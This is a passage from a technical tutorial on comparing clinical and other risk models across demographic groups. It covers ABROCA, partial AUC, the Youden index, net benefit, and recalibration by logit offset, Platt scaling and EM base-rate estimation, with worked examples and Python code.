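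Lotfinia and colleagues caution that a significant gap does not identify its cause or prove that the model is unfair. The models share the same patients, so their results are not independent. All are logistic regressions on fixed encoder outputs, and their cutoffs were not chosen for clinical use. However, a reanalysis of nine published studies found a similar contrast. In it, 36 of 49 gaps in error rates were significant, compared with at most one of 34 gaps in AUC.

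### When ROC curves cross

Shifting a group's scores leaves its ROC curve unchanged. Two groups can also have different curves with the same area beneath them. Suppose that in group G, half the positives have an unmistakable sign of disease and score above everyone else, while the other half score in the same range as the negatives. In group H, half the negatives are unmistakably healthy and score below everyone else, while the other half score in the same range as the positives.

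In both groups, half of the positive-negative pairs are easy and the model gets all of them right. It gets half of the remaining pairs right by chance, so both AUCs are 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75. The true positive rates are nevertheless very different:

| False positive rate | True positive rate in group G | True positive rate in group H |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 10% | 55% | 20% |
| 33% | 67% | 67% |
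| 50% | 75% | 100% |

The model works much better for group G when it selects patients for risky surgery, where false positives must be rare, but better for group H in a screening programme that must find every case. The programme can find all of group H's positives while flagging only half of its negatives, but it would have to flag everyone in group G to find all the positives there.

#### ABROCA

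To measure such differences, Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, proposed the absolute between-ROC area (ABROCA). This is the total area between two groups' curves, regardless of which is higher:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |TPR_G(f) − TPR_H(f)| df

Here TPR_G(f) is group G's true positive rate at the cutoff where its false positive rate is f. Group G's curve is 0.5 + 0.5f. Group H's is 2f until it reaches 1, where it stays. The curves cross at f = 1/3, and the area between them is 1/12 on each side of the crossing. These areas cancel in the AUC gap, which is zero, but ABROCA adds them to give 1/6, or about 0.17.

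ABROCA is never smaller than the AUC gap between the same two groups. It equals the gap if one group's curve is at least as high as the other's everywhere, so an ABROCA well above the gap means that the curves cross.

Gardner and colleagues computed ABROCA for five models that predict which students will drop out of online courses, comparing men and women in 44 courses. For one of the models, the men's and women's ROC curves met at four points in a business course. The model with the highest average AUC, 0.715, had an average ABROCA of 0.028, while two less accurate models had averages of 0.035. The model with the lowest average ABROCA, 0.018, had an AUC of only 0.558. When a model does little better than chance for either group, both curves lie near the diagonal and so near each other. An analyst should therefore report ABROCA together with each group's AUC.

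In a finite sample, ABROCA is almost always above zero, because noise separates the curves even when the true curves are identical. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) highlights this variation between samples, and *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) develops a significance test.

ABROCA also doesn't detect a shift in one group's scores, because it compares groups at equal false positive rates rather than at the same cutoff. The ABROCA between groups A and B is still zero after every score in group B rises by 0.5.

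#### Partial AUC

If only some false positive rates are acceptable, an analyst can use the partial AUC, which is the area under the curve within that range of rates. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average true positive rate there. For false positive rates from 0% to 20%, this average is 55% in group G and 20% in group H. From 50% to 100%, it is 88% in group G and 100% in group H. Gardner and colleagues note that ABROCA can be restricted to part of the curve in the same way.

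A partial AUC has to cover the false positive rates at which decisions are made in both groups. At the shared cutoff of 1.5, the false positive rate is 6.7% in group A and 15.9% in group B, whose scores are raised. A partial AUC for rates from 0% to 10% would therefore include the cutoff for group A but not for group B.

### AUC as an average over cutoffs

The full AUC includes every cutoff, even those nobody would use. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, works out how much each of them counts. The derivation uses the Youden index, which measures how well a single cutoff t separates positives from negatives:

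J(t) = true positive rate − false positive rate

The index is 0 for a rule that flags people at random and 1 for a cutoff that separates the classes perfectly. Baranovski's identity is

AUC = ½ + average of J(t)

where each cutoff counts in proportion to the number of people with scores there. To see why, use the score of a randomly chosen member of the group as the cutoff, and ignore ties. Let ρ be the base rate.

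With probability 1 − ρ, the chosen person is a negative. A random positive then has the higher score with probability AUC, and another random negative does so with probability ½. With probability ρ, the chosen person is a positive. Another random positive then has the higher score with probability ½, and a random negative does so with probability 1 − AUC. The averages are therefore

average true positive rate = (1 − ρ) × AUC + ρ × ½

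average false positive rate = (1 − ρ) × ½ + ρ × (1 − AUC)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (1 − ρ)(AUC − ½) + ρ(AUC − ½), which equals AUC − ½ for any base rate.

In the ten-person example, the Youden indices from the top of the table to the bottom are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Their average is 0.30, and adding 0.5 gives the same AUC as before, 0.80. The cutoff that flags only the top person has the same weight in this average as the cutoff that flags the top nine.

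AUC gives equal weight to every part of the ranking, so a model with a higher AUC can do worse at the cutoff in use. Baranovski describes a lender with ten applicants, five of whom would repay, and enough money for three loans. One model has an AUC of 0.80, but one of its top three applicants would default. Another has an AUC of 0.72, and all of its top three would repay. The first model has the higher AUC because it ranks applicants better near the bottom of the list, where the lender makes no loans.

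#### Using the same weights for both groups

The same problem arises when an analyst compares groups, because each group's AUC weights cutoffs by that group's own scores. In the original running example, 28% of group A and 11% of group B score above 1.5, so the weights differ. This difference doesn't distort the comparison, because it comes only from the base rates, which cancel in the derivation.

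The weights matter when positives or negatives have different scores in the two groups. Raising group B's scores by 0.5 also moves the weights up by 0.5, so the average of J stays the same even though the error rates at the shared cutoff change.

Baranovski's solution is to choose one set of weights for both groups. Let w(s) be the probability that the decision maker acts on a person with score s, where higher scores never make action less likely. The average of J with these weights is

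average of w(s) among positives − average of w(s) among negatives

Baranovski calls this the policy Youden index. It is the share of positives on whom the decision maker acts, minus the share of negatives. For a single cutoff, it is simply J at that cutoff. The table also includes a policy in which doctors treat half the people who score between 0.75 and 1.5 and everyone above 1.5:

| Weights | Group A | Group B, scores raised by 0.5 |
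|---|---|---|
| Each group's own scores (AUC − ½) | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| Treat everyone above 1.5 | 0.433 | 0.533 |
| Treat half between 0.75 and 1.5, and all above 1.5 | 0.490 | 0.513 |

When nobody knows the policy yet, an analyst can report the index for several plausible policies or weight cutoffs by the combined scores of both groups. These weights depend on the groups' relative sizes, and Baranovski leaves open whether they are a sensible default.

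### Hand's objection to AUC, and the reply

In *Measuring classifier performance* (2009), the statistician David Hand had already raised a similar objection to comparing models by AUC. His argument starts from how bad each kind of mistake is. If a false positive is as bad as a false negative, it is best to act on people whose risk is above 50%. If a false negative is nine times as bad, it is best to act on people whose risk is above 10%.

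Someone who doesn't know the relative severity of false positives and false negatives in advance can average a model's losses over many possible severity ratios, using the best cutoff for each. Hand shows that AUC amounts to such an average, but that the weight on each ratio depends on how many people the model places near the corresponding risk. AUC can therefore weight the same ratio differently for two models, although the severity of the errors has nothing to do with the model. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on their heights.

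In the running example, with calibrated probabilities, 16% of group A but only 3% of group B have a risk between 40% and 60%. On this reading of the AUC, decisions in which the two kinds of mistake are about equally serious would therefore count about five times as much in group A's AUC as in group B's.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the problem comes from assuming that everyone uses the best cutoff for their costs. They instead set the cutoff at the score of a randomly chosen person and choose the costs separately, with every balance of costs equally likely after adjustment for class sizes. The expected loss is then

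expected loss = (1 − AUC) / 2 + ¼

Neither choice depends on the model, so comparing AUCs on this basis is consistent. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of ¼, because random cutoffs are often bad.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate ...*, accept that AUC is consistent in this reading but think it is seldom useful. For a screening programme, this reading would mean that following up almost nobody is as likely as following up almost everyone. They add that whether a partial AUC is consistent depends on how one chooses its range and the cutoffs within it.

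Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, show that the right measure depends on how people set the cutoff. They compared two models on the same data, averaging the losses over all balances of costs:

| | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Expected loss with a fixed cutoff of 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
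| Expected loss if costs set the cutoff on predicted probability | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Expected loss if costs set the share of people flagged | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Naive Bayes has the higher AUC, but it is the better choice only if costs determine what share of people to flag. The decision tree does better with either kind of cutoff on the predicted probability.

AUC therefore suits group comparisons for a programme that will select the same share of each group but has not yet decided what share. It is less suitable for a hospital that applies one risk cutoff to everyone. Flach and colleagues call AUC undoubtedly coherent as a measure of ranking, and the dispute does not affect that use.

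Hand's alternative, the H measure, fixes the weights on costs in advance. But it depends on the base rate, so it doesn't by itself solve the problem of comparing groups. The default weights proposed in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) also depend on the sizes of the two classes, so an analyst who used them to compute the measure separately for groups A and B would again weight the same costs differently in each group.

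### Net benefit in each group

The Youden index compares a share of the positives with a share of the negatives. In group B, negatives outnumber positives nine to one, so 1% of the negatives is nine times as many people as 1% of the positives. Net benefit takes this into account by counting people:

net benefit = (true positives − h × false positives) / everyone in the group

The number h is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive. If it pays to act on people whose risk is above r, then h = r / (1 − r). Equal costs mean a risk of 50% and h = 1. At the cutoff of 1.5 in the original running example, the results per 1,000 people are:

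| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 250 | 50 |
| False positives | 33 | 60 |
| Net benefit with equal costs | +0.217 | −0.010 |

Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, so group B would be slightly better off without the model at this cutoff. Yet the two groups have the same ROC curve, AUC and policy Youden index.

The results differ because the base rates differ. A score of 1.5 means a 75% risk in group A but a 25% risk in group B, which is too low to justify acting when a false positive does as much harm as a false negative. If false positives did a third as much harm, group B's net benefit would be +0.030.

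In Python, with h = 1 for equal costs:

```python
cutoff, h = 1.5, 1.0

for name, rows in data.groupby("group"):
    flagged = rows["score"] > cutoff
    positive = rows["outcome"] == 1
    tpr = flagged[positive].mean()
    fpr = flagged[~positive].mean()
    benefit = (flagged & positive).mean() - h * (flagged & ~positive).mean()
    print(name, tpr, fpr, tpr - fpr, benefit)
```

#### Accounting for how many people are ill to begin with

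Net benefit can show whether a model helps a group, but it is less suitable for ranking groups. Its highest possible value is the base rate, so it could never exceed 0.10 in group B. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, point out another problem. A policy of treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, although it does more harm where the disease is more common. The usual formula leaves out a term for the base rate, which makes no difference when comparing models on the same people but does when comparing groups. They restore it:

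subgroup net benefit = 1 − base rate + λ × net benefit

λ measures how well the treatment works, from 0 if it is useless to 1 if it fully removes the burden of the disease. The whole expression equals 1 if the disease places no burden on the group, and 0 if everyone has the disease and nobody gets treatment. With λ = 1, using the model raises group A's value from 0.50 to 0.717 and lowers group B's from 0.90 to 0.890. Group A is still worse off than group B, even though only group A gains from the model.

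Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts type 2 diabetes within five years, using records of 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. People with a risk above 15% would join a programme to improve their diet and exercise. They set λ to 0.58, because one such programme had reduced new cases of diabetes by 58%. The table gives subgroup net benefit multiplied by 10,000:

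| Group | Nobody treated | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

The model helped every group and narrowed the gap between white and Asian people from 421 to 373. A version without ethnicity underestimated Asian people's risk, and their result was 32 points lower.

Looking only at the gap would have been misleading, because offering the programme to a random 5% of people narrowed the gap by 25 points but left both white and Asian people worse off than if nobody had joined. A second model, for lung cancer screening, had much smaller effects, raising the result from 9,933 to 9,938 for the most deprived fifth of the population and from 9,975 to 9,976 for the least deprived fifth.

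Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend routinely reporting subgroup net benefit for new clinical models. Net benefit depends on the risk cutoff and on λ, both of which may differ between groups. In the diabetes example, they used the same values for everyone, so the gains for Black and Asian people rest on the assumption that the programme works as well for them as for white people.

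## Correcting a base-rate gap with one or two numbers per group

In the running example, a score of 1.5 means a 75% risk in group A and a 25% risk in group B. A doctor who knew this could make sensible decisions in both groups, but a model calibrated only for group A predicts 75% for both. Fixing its probabilities usually takes one or two numbers per group and no retraining.

This kind of correction, called recalibration, changes the predicted probabilities but not their ranking within each group. AUC depends only on that ranking, so recalibration cannot close an AUC gap between groups. Recalibration is meant to produce an ideally calibrated model, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* describes AUC as measuring how well a model would perform if it were ideally calibrated.

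### Deriving the logit offset from Bayes's theorem

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes's theorem into addition:

log-odds of the outcome = log-odds of the base rate + log of the likelihood ratio

Suppose a model is calibrated for a population with base rate π₀, and an analyst wants to use it in a group with base rate π. Under label shift, a given score has the same likelihood ratio in both. Only the first term differs, so the correction is

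corrected log-odds = predicted log-odds + offset

offset = ln(π / (1 − π)) − ln(π₀ / (1 − π₀))

This logit offset doesn't depend on the score, so one number per group corrects every prediction exactly. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the correction for any number of classes. It multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

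For a model calibrated on group A and used in group B, the offset is ln(0.1 / 0.9) − ln(0.5 / 0.5) = −2.197, which divides everyone's predicted odds by nine. A prediction of 50% becomes 10%, and one of 90% becomes 50%. The corrected predictions equal the true risks in group B, so the average prediction falls from 35% to the base rate of 10%, while the AUC stays at 0.856.

Rescaling the probabilities themselves would not work as well. Multiplying all of them by 10/35 would also bring the average down to 10%, but people with a true risk of 50% would get a prediction of 26%.

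The π₀ in the formula is the base rate for which the model was calibrated, not its average prediction in the new group. Using the average prediction instead gives an offset of ln(0.1 / 0.9) − ln(0.35 / 0.65) ≈ −1.6, which is too small in magnitude and leaves the average at 15%.

That base rate may not match any group's. If a developer trains one model on equal numbers from groups A and B, without group membership as an input, the combined base rate is 30%. The model's probabilities are then too low for group A and too high for group B, and the offsets are +0.85 for A and −1.35 for B. Developers also often train on data balanced to have as many positives as negatives, which makes π₀ 50% whatever the groups' base rates.

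### Corrections in order of complexity

An offset is the simplest of several corrections. Each one further down this table assumes less about the group but has to learn more from its recorded outcomes:

| Correction | Numbers fitted to the group's outcomes | Assumption | Within-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset from a known base rate | 0 | Label shift | Unchanged |
| Fitted offset | 1 | The log-odds are wrong by the same amount for everyone | Unchanged |
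| Platt scaling | 2 | The correct log-odds are a straight-line function of the predicted ones | Unchanged if the slope is positive |
| Flexible curve | Several | A higher prediction means a higher risk | May change slightly |
| Separate model | One per feature, plus an intercept | The group has enough data to train on | May change |

*Learning from drops*, a review of cancer tests on blood and other body fluids, recommends choosing a correction based on what is wrong with the model. If the model still discriminates well but its probabilities are systematically off, fitting an offset, or an offset and a slope, may be enough. Re-estimating the effects of individual features makes sense when those effects differ substantially in the new population.

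All of these corrections require each person's group at prediction time. They can also change who scores above a shared cutoff and how people from different groups rank against each other.

### Using a known base rate

A disease registry or an earlier survey may provide a group's base rate even when nobody has matched outcomes to the model's predictions. An analyst can then calculate the offset without labelled data from the group, but the offset will be wrong if the rate is wrong. If an analyst wrongly believed that group B's base rate was 15%, people with a true risk of 25% would get a prediction of 35%.

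The more serious danger is that label shift doesn't hold. Suppose that in groups J and K everyone's risk is either 20% or 80%, and the model predicts it correctly. Half of group J has the higher risk, compared with a tenth of group K. The base rates are 50% and 26%, and the difference is pure covariate shift. An analyst who knew only the base rates would compute an offset of −1.05 for group K, with this result:

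| | Share of group K | Before the offset | After the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk people | 90% | 20% | 8% |
| Higher-risk people | 10% | 80% | 58% |
| Average prediction | | 26% | 13% |

A difference in base rates is only a problem if the predictions misstate it. Here the features already accounted for the difference, so adding the offset made correct predictions wrong.

An analyst can detect the mistake without individual outcomes by comparing a group's average prediction with its base rate. In group K, the two are equal before the offset, so the predictions need no correction, and applying the offset lowers their average to half the base rate. In group B, where the base rate is 10%, the offset lowers the average prediction from 35% to 10%. An analyst should always make this comparison both before and after the offset. If the average prediction still differs from the base rate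 afterward, label shift does not hold or the model was never calibrated for π₀.

Published medical models show how often the formula goes wrong. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, moved three models to new patients, and Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a fourth, for coronary artery disease. In the table, the offset in the third column follows from the two base rates, and the last column is the one that actually fitted the new patients' outcomes:

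| Outcome | Base rate, original and new patients | Offset implied by the base rates | Offset that fitted the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious infection in children with fever | 13%, 11% | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| Slow-growing prostate cancer | 20%, 49% | +1.35 | +2.58 |
| Death after brain injury | 24%, 34% | +0.49 | −0.01 |
| Coronary artery disease | 31%, 44% | +0.56 | −1.04 |

The formula was right only for the children with fever, whom the same hospital had treated in a later period. In the brain injury study, the model already predicted the higher death rate from age, movement responses and pupil reactions, much as in group K. The coronary model overestimated risk even though the disease was more common among the new patients, so an offset based on base rates would have made its predictions worse.

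These comparisons are between hospitals and between ways of recruiting patients. Demographic groups within one hospital may differ less, but that needs to be checked.

When only the frequency of the outcome changes, adjusting one number can be enough to correct the model. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports simulations in which the event rate rose or fell over time. Without updates, the model's average predictions drifted further from the observed rate. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too moderate, stayed within 0.02 of 1. Its C-index, a counterpart of AUC for survival data, was about the same with and without updates.

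### Fitting the offset to recorded outcomes

If the group has recorded outcomes, an analyst can estimate the offset directly by fitting a logistic regression with the coefficient on the predicted log-odds fixed at 1 and only the intercept free. The fitted intercept is the offset. Adding it to each predicted log-odds makes the group's average prediction equal to its observed share of positives.

A fitted offset works whenever the model's log-odds are wrong by the same amount for everyone in the group, whether or not label shift holds. For example, the base rates implied only about half of the offset the prostate model needed, so label shift did not hold. But the model's calibration slope among the 278 new patients was 1.01, and the fitted offset of 2.58 corrected both low and high predictions well on average.

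The precision of the offset depends on how many people the group has and how uncertain their outcomes are:

standard error ≈ 1 / √( Σ p(1 − p) )

The sum runs over everyone in the labelled sample, and p is the corrected probability. A person with a risk near 50% adds about 0.25, while one with a risk of 1% adds about 0.01. Since p(1 − p) is less than p, the sum is less than the expected number of positives, so with 100 positives the standard error is at least about 0.10.

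In group B, p(1 − p) averages 0.068, which gives the standard errors in the third column. The last column is for the slope, the second number in Platt scaling:

| People from group B | Positives | Standard error of the offset | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

*Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) calculates that estimating the offset with a standard error below 0.15 takes 50 to 100 positives, and estimating the slope with the same precision takes 40 to 280. These figures cover base rates from 5% to 30% and AUCs from 0.64 to 0.85. The slope is easier to estimate when the AUC is high, because the predictions are more spread out.

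Even a rough offset can improve predictions a lot. With 20 positives from group B, the offset's 95% margin is about ±0.53. People with a true risk of 25% would get a prediction between 16% and 36%, compared with 75% without a correction. But when the original error is small, the noise in the offset can be larger than the error it removes. An analyst with little data should leave the predictions unchanged unless the offset is clearly different from zero.

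Fitted offsets inherit any errors in the records. If doctors miss a fifth of group B's positives, a true base rate of 10% is recorded as 8%, and the fitted offset makes the predictions agree with the recorded rate.

### Adding a slope: Platt scaling by group

Matching the average does not guarantee that individual predictions are right. Suppose again that group B's positives are milder cases, whose scores average 1 instead of 1.5. The base rate is still 10%, but a high score is now weaker evidence of the outcome. The offset that brings the average prediction to 10% is −2.04, and it leaves errors at both ends:

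| Score | Prediction after the offset | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 6% |
| 1 | 16% | 15% |
| 2 | 46% | 33% |
| 3 | 79% | 58% |

The high predictions are too high and the low ones too low, because the model treats differences in score as more informative than they are in this group. Platt scaling corrects this with a second number:

corrected log-odds = slope × predicted log-odds + offset

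The slope makes predictions less extreme if it is below 1 and more extreme if it is above 1. With a slope of 0.67 and an offset of −1.95, the corrected predictions equal the true risk at every score, but group B's AUC stays at 0.76, well below group A's 0.856.

To fit both corrections in Python, given a table of people with known outcomes:

```python
import numpy as np
import statsmodels.api as sm

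for name, rows in labelled.groupby("group"):
    p = rows["probability"].to_numpy().clip(1e-6, 1 - 1e-6)
    y = rows["outcome"].to_numpy()
    z = np.log(p / (1 - p))
    family = sm.families.Binomial()

    offset_only = sm.GLM(y, np.ones(len(y)), family=family, offset=z).fit()
    platt = sm.GLM(y, sm.add_constant(z), family=family).fit()

    print(name, "offset:", offset_only.params, offset_only.bse)
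    print(name, "offset and slope:", platt.params, platt.bse)
```

Fitting the second model also tests the first. If the fitted slope is within about two standard errors of 1, the data give no clear reason to prefer Platt scaling to an offset. In small groups, fitting a slope can make predictions worse. With 10 positives from group B, the slope's standard error is 0.29, so a model whose true slope is 1 could easily get a fitted slope of 0.7 or 1.3. As a rough rule, fitting a slope helps only if the true slope differs from 1 by more than one standard error.

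A negative slope means that higher predictions go with lower risk in the group. Applying it would reverse the ranking, for example turning an AUC of 0.45 into 0.55. An analyst who finds a negative slope should check for a coding error or a very small sample before using the correction.

Platt scaling does not always improve calibration for new people. Roy and colleagues fitted its two numbers separately for each insurance group in their synthetic cohorts, using 15% of the patients for the fit and another 15% for evaluation. They measured the average gap between predicted and observed rates within each group. It shrank in 33 of 48 runs, from 0.064 to 0.058 on average. An analyst should therefore test a correction on people who were not used to fit it, and drop it if it doesn't help them.

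### Flexible curves and separate models

Even Platt scaling can leave errors, for instance if the predictions are right up to 30% and too high above that. An analyst can check by sorting the group's members into bands of corrected risk and comparing the average prediction with the observed rate in each band. The analyst can then fit a flexible curve to the pattern. Isotonic regression, a common method, merges neighbouring scores until the observed rates never fall as the scores rise.

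Merging creates ties, so this method can change the AUC. In the ten-person example, isotonic regression produces four levels of predicted probability: 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%. The AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.88, but only because the regression was fitted to the outcomes of the same ten people. The AUC of the original scores is the one to report when comparing groups.

Flexible curves also need more data. In *Calibration*, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 positives and 200 negatives for a precise curve, and say that checking only the offset and slope is defensible in small datasets. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* plots 100 calibration curves for a model of hospital patients with covid-19, each from a random sample of 100 people with about 43 positives. The predictions are perfectly calibrated by construction, yet the curves vary widely around the diagonal.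 Fitting a correction to any one of them would mostly add noise.

The most thorough option is to fit a separate model for the group, with the same features but re-estimated effects. Unlike the others, it can change the ranking substantially, so it is the only correction in the table that might close an AUC gap. If the group is small, it can also lose much of what the original model learned from people outside the group.

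Vergouwe and colleagues propose a way to choose between the original model, an offset, Platt scaling and a full refit. It compares how well each version fits the group's outcomes, using a likelihood ratio test that allows for the number of fitted values:

1. Compare the refitted model with the original one. If the refit is not significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the refit with the offset. If it is not significantly better, use the offset.
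3. Otherwise, compare the refit with Platt scaling. If it is not significantly better, use Platt scaling.
4. Otherwise, use the refitted model.

For the prostate model, the refit was far better than the original but not significantly better than the offset (p = 0.40), so the procedure selected the offset. The refit estimated the effects of seven features from 278 men, and it overfitted. Vergouwe and colleagues estimated that its calibration slope would be 0.86 in new patients, or 0.76 if they had refitted the model on just the first 100 men. All four versions had an AUC of 0.75.

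The procedure chose the full refit when it could use all the data, which covered 822 patients with brain injury and 2,019 with childhood fever. With small subsets of the brain injury data, it usually kept the original model or chose Platt scaling, and with less fever data it most often kept the original. Each full refit raised the AUC by only 0.01. A separate model will rarely be worthwhile for a group with a few dozen positives.

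### Estimating a base rate without outcomes

An analyst who has predictions for a group but not its outcomes or base rate can estimate the base rate from those predictions if label shift holds.

The older approach uses the true and false positive rates from a labelled population. At a cutoff of 1.5, these are 50% and 6.7% in the running example, and 11.0% of group B scores above the cutoff. The base rate that would produce this share is

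base rate = (share above the cutoff − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

which gives (11.0 − 6.7) / (50 − 6.7), or 10%.

Saerens and colleagues use all the predicted probabilities instead of a single cutoff:

1. Start with the base rate for which the model was calibrated.
2. Compute the offset for the current estimate of the group's base rate, and apply it to the model's original predictions.
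3. Take the average of the corrected predictions as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

This is an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, a standard way to fit a model when some data are missing, in this case the outcomes. In a large sample from group B, the estimate starts at 50%, falls to 35%, 26% and 20% in the first three rounds, and settles at 10%, so stopping too early leaves it too high.

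Saerens and colleagues tested both approaches on artificial data with a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. They also tried three medical datasets. These are some of the averages:

| Data | True base rate | EM estimate | Estimate from error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| Artificial | 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| Artificial | 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |
| Diabetes | 20% | 24.8% | 31.3% |
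| Breast cancer | 20% | 18.0% | 26.2% |
| Liver disorders | 20% | 24.6% | 21.5% |

EM was closer in five of these six cases. On the artificial data, its estimates were biased towards the training data's base rate of 50% because the network's probabilities were imperfect. An estimate of 14.7% instead of 10% makes the corrected odds about one and a half times too high. Correcting the predictions with these estimates still helped. In the diabetes data, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3%, compared with 78.3% with the true base rate.

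In the artificial data, adjusting slightly lowered accuracy when the base rates were equal, so Saerens and colleagues recommend first testing whether the rate has changed. Their likelihood ratio test detected the difference in all ten runs at each of the eight base rates other than 50%, and gave no false positives in the ten runs at 50%.

Later work has focused on the probabilities that go into the algorithm. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that temperature scaling, which corrects the slope but not the offset, leaves average predictions that don't match the class shares. It therefore corrects both before running EM. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021), this combination did better in experiments than two methods that estimate the shift from error rates and then retrain the model.

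*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) notes that EM needs fully calibrated probabilities to find the true rate. It proposes a method that starts with the most confident predictions and updates the base rate one case at a time. The method beat EM on two standard sets of small images. But it assumes that the classifier is confident about most cases, and it makes its final estimate by counting how often each class is the more likely one. In group B, only about 4% of people have a risk above 50%, so even with perfect probabilities the estimate would be far below the true 10%. The method suits image recognition better than risk prediction, where positives and negatives overlap.

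#### Why the estimate can be badly wrong

Without outcomes, none of these methods can distinguish a higher base rate from some other reason for high scores. If a different scanner raises every score in group B by 0.5, 21% of the group scores above the cutoff of 1.5. The formula based on error rates then gives a base rate of about a third instead of the true 10%.

Covariate shift can cause larger errors in the EM estimate. In group J, 20% of the negatives have a predicted risk of 80%. If the same were true of group K's negatives, at least 20% of group K would have that prediction, even if the group had no positives. Only 10% do, so the EM estimate of group K's base rate falls to zero. The true base rate is 26%, which equals the average of the model's predictions for the group. An analyst should therefore check any such estimate against outcomes for at least a small random sample of the group.

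### How much labelled data a group needs: a study of human values in text

*Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) compares several of these methods on real groups. The study used a model that estimates whether a sentence appeals to each of 19 human values, such as security or achievement. The texts were news articles and party manifestos, originally written in nine languages and translated into English where necessary. The groups were the original languages and the two genres, and the base rate was the share of sentences that expert annotators judged to express a value.

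They tested how well each method recovered the differences in base rates between languages. There were 684 such differences, one for each value and pair of languages, and 126 of them were statistically significant in the experts' labels. The last three methods in the table used about 58 annotated documents from each language:

| Method | Average error, percentage points | Significant differences found |
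|---|---|---|
| Count the sentences above a cutoff | 1.29 | 49% |
| Platt scaling, one correction for all languages | 1.41 | 58% |
| EM | 3.91 | 45% |
| Experts' labels for the annotated documents, without the model | 1.34 | 74% |
| Average prediction plus its error on the annotated documents | 0.94 | 86% |
| Platt scaling for each language | 0.90 | 86% |

After a single Platt correction, the predicted total across all languages was right, but the predicted differences between languages were only 37% of their actual size. This happened because the model captured only part of what made a value more common in one language than in another. Calibration on the whole population does not reveal this base-rate gap.

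EM, by contrast, exaggerated differences between languages twofold and differences between manifestos and news 3.9-fold, because the genres did not fit the label-shift assumption. For one value, concern for the welfare of others, the classifier flagged 8.1% of manifesto sentences that did not express it, compared with 2.8% in news. The additional high scores in manifestos inflated EM's estimate of the base rate there.

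Yeste and Rosso also report results with fewer documents, but for the method that adds the average error to the average prediction, not for Platt scaling. Like a fitted offset, that method estimates one number per group for each value. With about 22 documents per language, it found 60% of the significant differences, compared with 51% for simple counts. With about six documents per language, it did worse than simple counts.

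Documents contain many sentences, so these samples are larger than they seem. A typical value appears in about 3% of sentences, which gives roughly 50 positives per language in the full sample, 19 in the middle one and 5 in the smallest. But sentences from the same document tend to express the same values, so they provide less information than the same number of independent people would. The results are broadly in line with the standard errors for group B, where an offset based on 10 positives is rough and one based on 100 is fairly precise.

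One limitation of the study is that a different team annotated each language, and the share of sentences labelled with any value ranged from 30% to 86%. Yeste and Rosso point out that corrections fitted to each language reproduce its team's habits along with any real differences. Part of the advantage of Platt scaling by language may therefore come from predicting how each team labels sentences. Similarly, if two hospitals record a diagnosis by different standards, an offset fitted at each hospital will make the model agree with that hospital's records.

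## Ranking people from different groups against each other

Correcting each group's probabilities changes how people from one group rank against people from another. Within-group AUCs don't reflect this change, because both people in every pair belong to the same group. But many decisions compare people across groups. A hospital with a single waiting list may treat the highest-scoring patients first, whatever their group. In an example from Baranovski, a court applies one cutoff to everyone, detaining every defendant with a score above 7.

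### Pooled AUC as a weighted average

The pooled AUC, computed over all groups together, includes pairs from different groups. For these pairs, Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, define the cross-group AUC, the chance that a random positive of one group outscores a random negative of another. They show that the pooled AUC is a weighted average:

pooled AUC = Σ (share of all positives who are in g) × (share of all negatives who are in h) × AUC(g, h)

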